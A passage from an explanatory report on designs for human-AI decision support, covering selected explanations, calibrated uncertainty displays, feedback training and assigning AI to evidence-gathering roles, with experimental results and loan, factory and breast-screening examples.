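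*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the content of explanations in more detail. People predicted whether someone had a high income or would reoffend, with advice from a model that was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a comment on how each fact about the person might have led to the advice. It had no access to the model's workings, so its comments were plausible but did not necessarily describe how the model produced its advice. Showing all the comments at once, or one at a time in random order, made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

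Li and colleagues then wrote a program to choose the comments. It predicted what the person would decide without help and combined this prediction with the AI's advice to get a "target" decision, which was usually more accurate than either. It then used earlier participants' reactions to pick the comments that seemed most likely to move the person towards the target.

In an experiment with 844 people, the chosen comments reduced overreliance in both tasks compared with the AI's advice alone. They also made people more accurate at predicting incomes, but Li and colleagues report no significant gain in accuracy at predicting reoffending. People needed fewer comments too. For incomes, they needed about three per case instead of five.

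Whether this counts as explanation is debatable. About two thirds of the comments supported the AI's advice when the program was steering people towards it, compared with 11% to 15% when it was steering them away. People see arguments selected to favour a decision the program has already chosen. If that decision really is more accurate, a lender could show it to the loan officer directly, and she would then know which way the system was steering her. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push judges towards harsher decisions for a particular group.

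Both kinds of adaptation need many similar cases with known outcomes. The first also needs outcomes to arrive quickly, so that people can adjust their trust. Factory quality control might meet these conditions. Adaptation would be much harder for loans, because outcomes take years and don't exist for refused applicants.

### Showing how sure the AI is

An uncertainty display shows the AI's confidence in its answer as a number, or a probability for each possible answer. These numbers are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

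Cohen and colleagues compared probabilities with explanations directly. In one experiment, 100 people each solved ten visual puzzles, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. Their LSAT experiment, described earlier, also included a group that saw probabilities. In both experiments, 20 people saw each kind of support, and the AI was right on six of the ten questions. The table compares a written rationale from a language model with a probability for every possible answer.

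| | Puzzles: rationale | Puzzles: probabilities | LSAT: rationale | LSAT: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 84.2% | 75.8% | 89.2% | 55.0% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 16.2% | 37.5% | 47.5% | 35.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 57.0% | 60.5% | 72.5% | 47.0% |

(The accuracy figure for puzzle rationales follows from the two rates above it.)

Probabilities seem to have helped people catch errors in the puzzles, but the differences between the kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). For the LSAT questions, the rationales were clearly better, and people who saw probabilities were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer (48.5%).

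A reader can check a written rationale, but not a probability, against the question. The probabilities may also have differed in quality, since a specialised puzzle-solving model produced one set and ChatGPT-5 the other.

People could have made better use of the puzzle probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been under a rule that used the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, about nine percentage points higher than people achieved with the same information. They made this calculation after the experiment, so the rule might do less well on new puzzles.

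In the meal experiment, a simpler display added the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low. One of the groups that saw the AI's advice immediately used this display, and their overall results were not significantly different from those of people who saw only explanations.

An uncertainty display is probably the easiest of these designs to use under time pressure, because a person can read a number in a second. It also suits predictions that nobody can check at the time. "This pump has a 30% chance of failing within two weeks" would help the engineer decide whether to stop the line, as long as about 30% of pumps with that estimate do fail in that time. The factory has to test this on past alerts, which is harder when repairs have prevented some of the failures.

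### Practice with feedback

Feedback on the AI's past accuracy could also help people decide how often to follow it. Buijsman reports that in the 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants found out halfway through how often the model had been right. Afterwards, they agreed with it in about 75% of cases if it had been right 55% of the time, 80% to 85% if it had been right 80% of the time, and 85% to 90% if it had never been wrong. They adjusted in the right direction, but not by much. This feedback also doesn't show people in which cases to follow the AI.

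More detailed feedback doesn't fully solve the problem either. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the right answer after every problem, yet the doctors among them still rejected most correct diagnoses when their trust was low. Everyone got this feedback, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

Instruction without feedback can make people perform worse. Buijsman describes a 2023 study of 758 consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. On a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants who had a short training session on using it did 29% worse than those without AI, while those who used it without training did 16% worse. Buijsman thinks the training probably made people more willing to copy GPT-4's answers.

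None of these experiments gave one group feedback and another group explanations, so they can't show which works better. Feedback has a practical advantage because staff can get it by practising on stored cases before they start, without slowing their work afterwards. This practice would work well for circuit boards or leases, where the employer knows the right answers and can include plenty of the AI's typical mistakes.

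### Giving the AI a different job

In all the designs so far, someone has to judge the AI's output about the decision itself. Buijsman would rather use opaque AI for other parts of the work, as with the sepsis system that suggests tests, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. He also describes a 2023 Swedish study of breast screening. Two radiologists normally examine each scan, but in the study one radiologist and an AI examined it independently. If either found something suspicious, the woman went for further tests. This caught more cancers than the usual method and took much less of the radiologists' time.

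A loan officer could use AI much as doctors use the sepsis system. Take the applicant with an income of 40 thousand and two missed payments, who scored 0 when she needed 10. The AI might suggest that the officer ask the bank about the second missed payment, instead of recommending a refusal. Nobody would have to explain the AI's suggestion, because the decision would depend on the bank's answer. If the bank admits a mistake, the officer removes that payment, the score rises to 10 and the applicant gets the loan. If the bank confirms the missed payment, the officer refuses and can give the lender's rule and the bank's letter as reasons.

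One objection is that this wastes an accurate model. In the earlier example, the model was right on 80 of 100 loans, and an officer working without its advice was right on 70. To match the model, she would have to correct ten of her 30 mistakes with the help of the AI's suggestions. If she corrected only five, she would still make 25 mistakes, five more than the model.

But few people follow a model every time. Of the two officers who saw its recommendations, one was right on 83 loans and the other on 73. Suggestions that helped an officer avoid five mistakes would bring that officer to 75, between those two results. So a lender needs to know how accurate its own officers are with recommendations before it can tell what it would give up.

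The lender could also copy the breast-screening study by having the officer and the model judge each loan separately and a second officer decide the cases where they disagree. In the example, they agree on 74 loans, of which 62 are right. The second officer would have to judge 18 of the other 26 correctly to match the model's 80 correct decisions. She would just manage that if she were right 70% of the time, as officers are on average. But the first officer was right on only eight of those 26, and a colleague with the same training might well make the same mistakes. The second officer would also never see the 12 loans that the first officer and the model both got wrong.

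The objection is therefore stronger for loans than for breast screening. A woman with a suspicious scan can have another test that gives better evidence, but no test can show whether an applicant will repay. A second loan officer is likely to improve accuracy only if she learns something new, for example from payslips or a phone call. Otherwise the lender may have to accept more wrong decisions to be able to give applicants reasons.

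This approach suits work where people have time to collect more evidence that can at least partly settle the question. A factory could treat a pump alert as a request for an inspection instead of advice to stop the line. The technician's readings would then justify the repair, whatever pattern had triggered the alert. If the pump might fail within minutes, the engineer would have to act on the alert itself.
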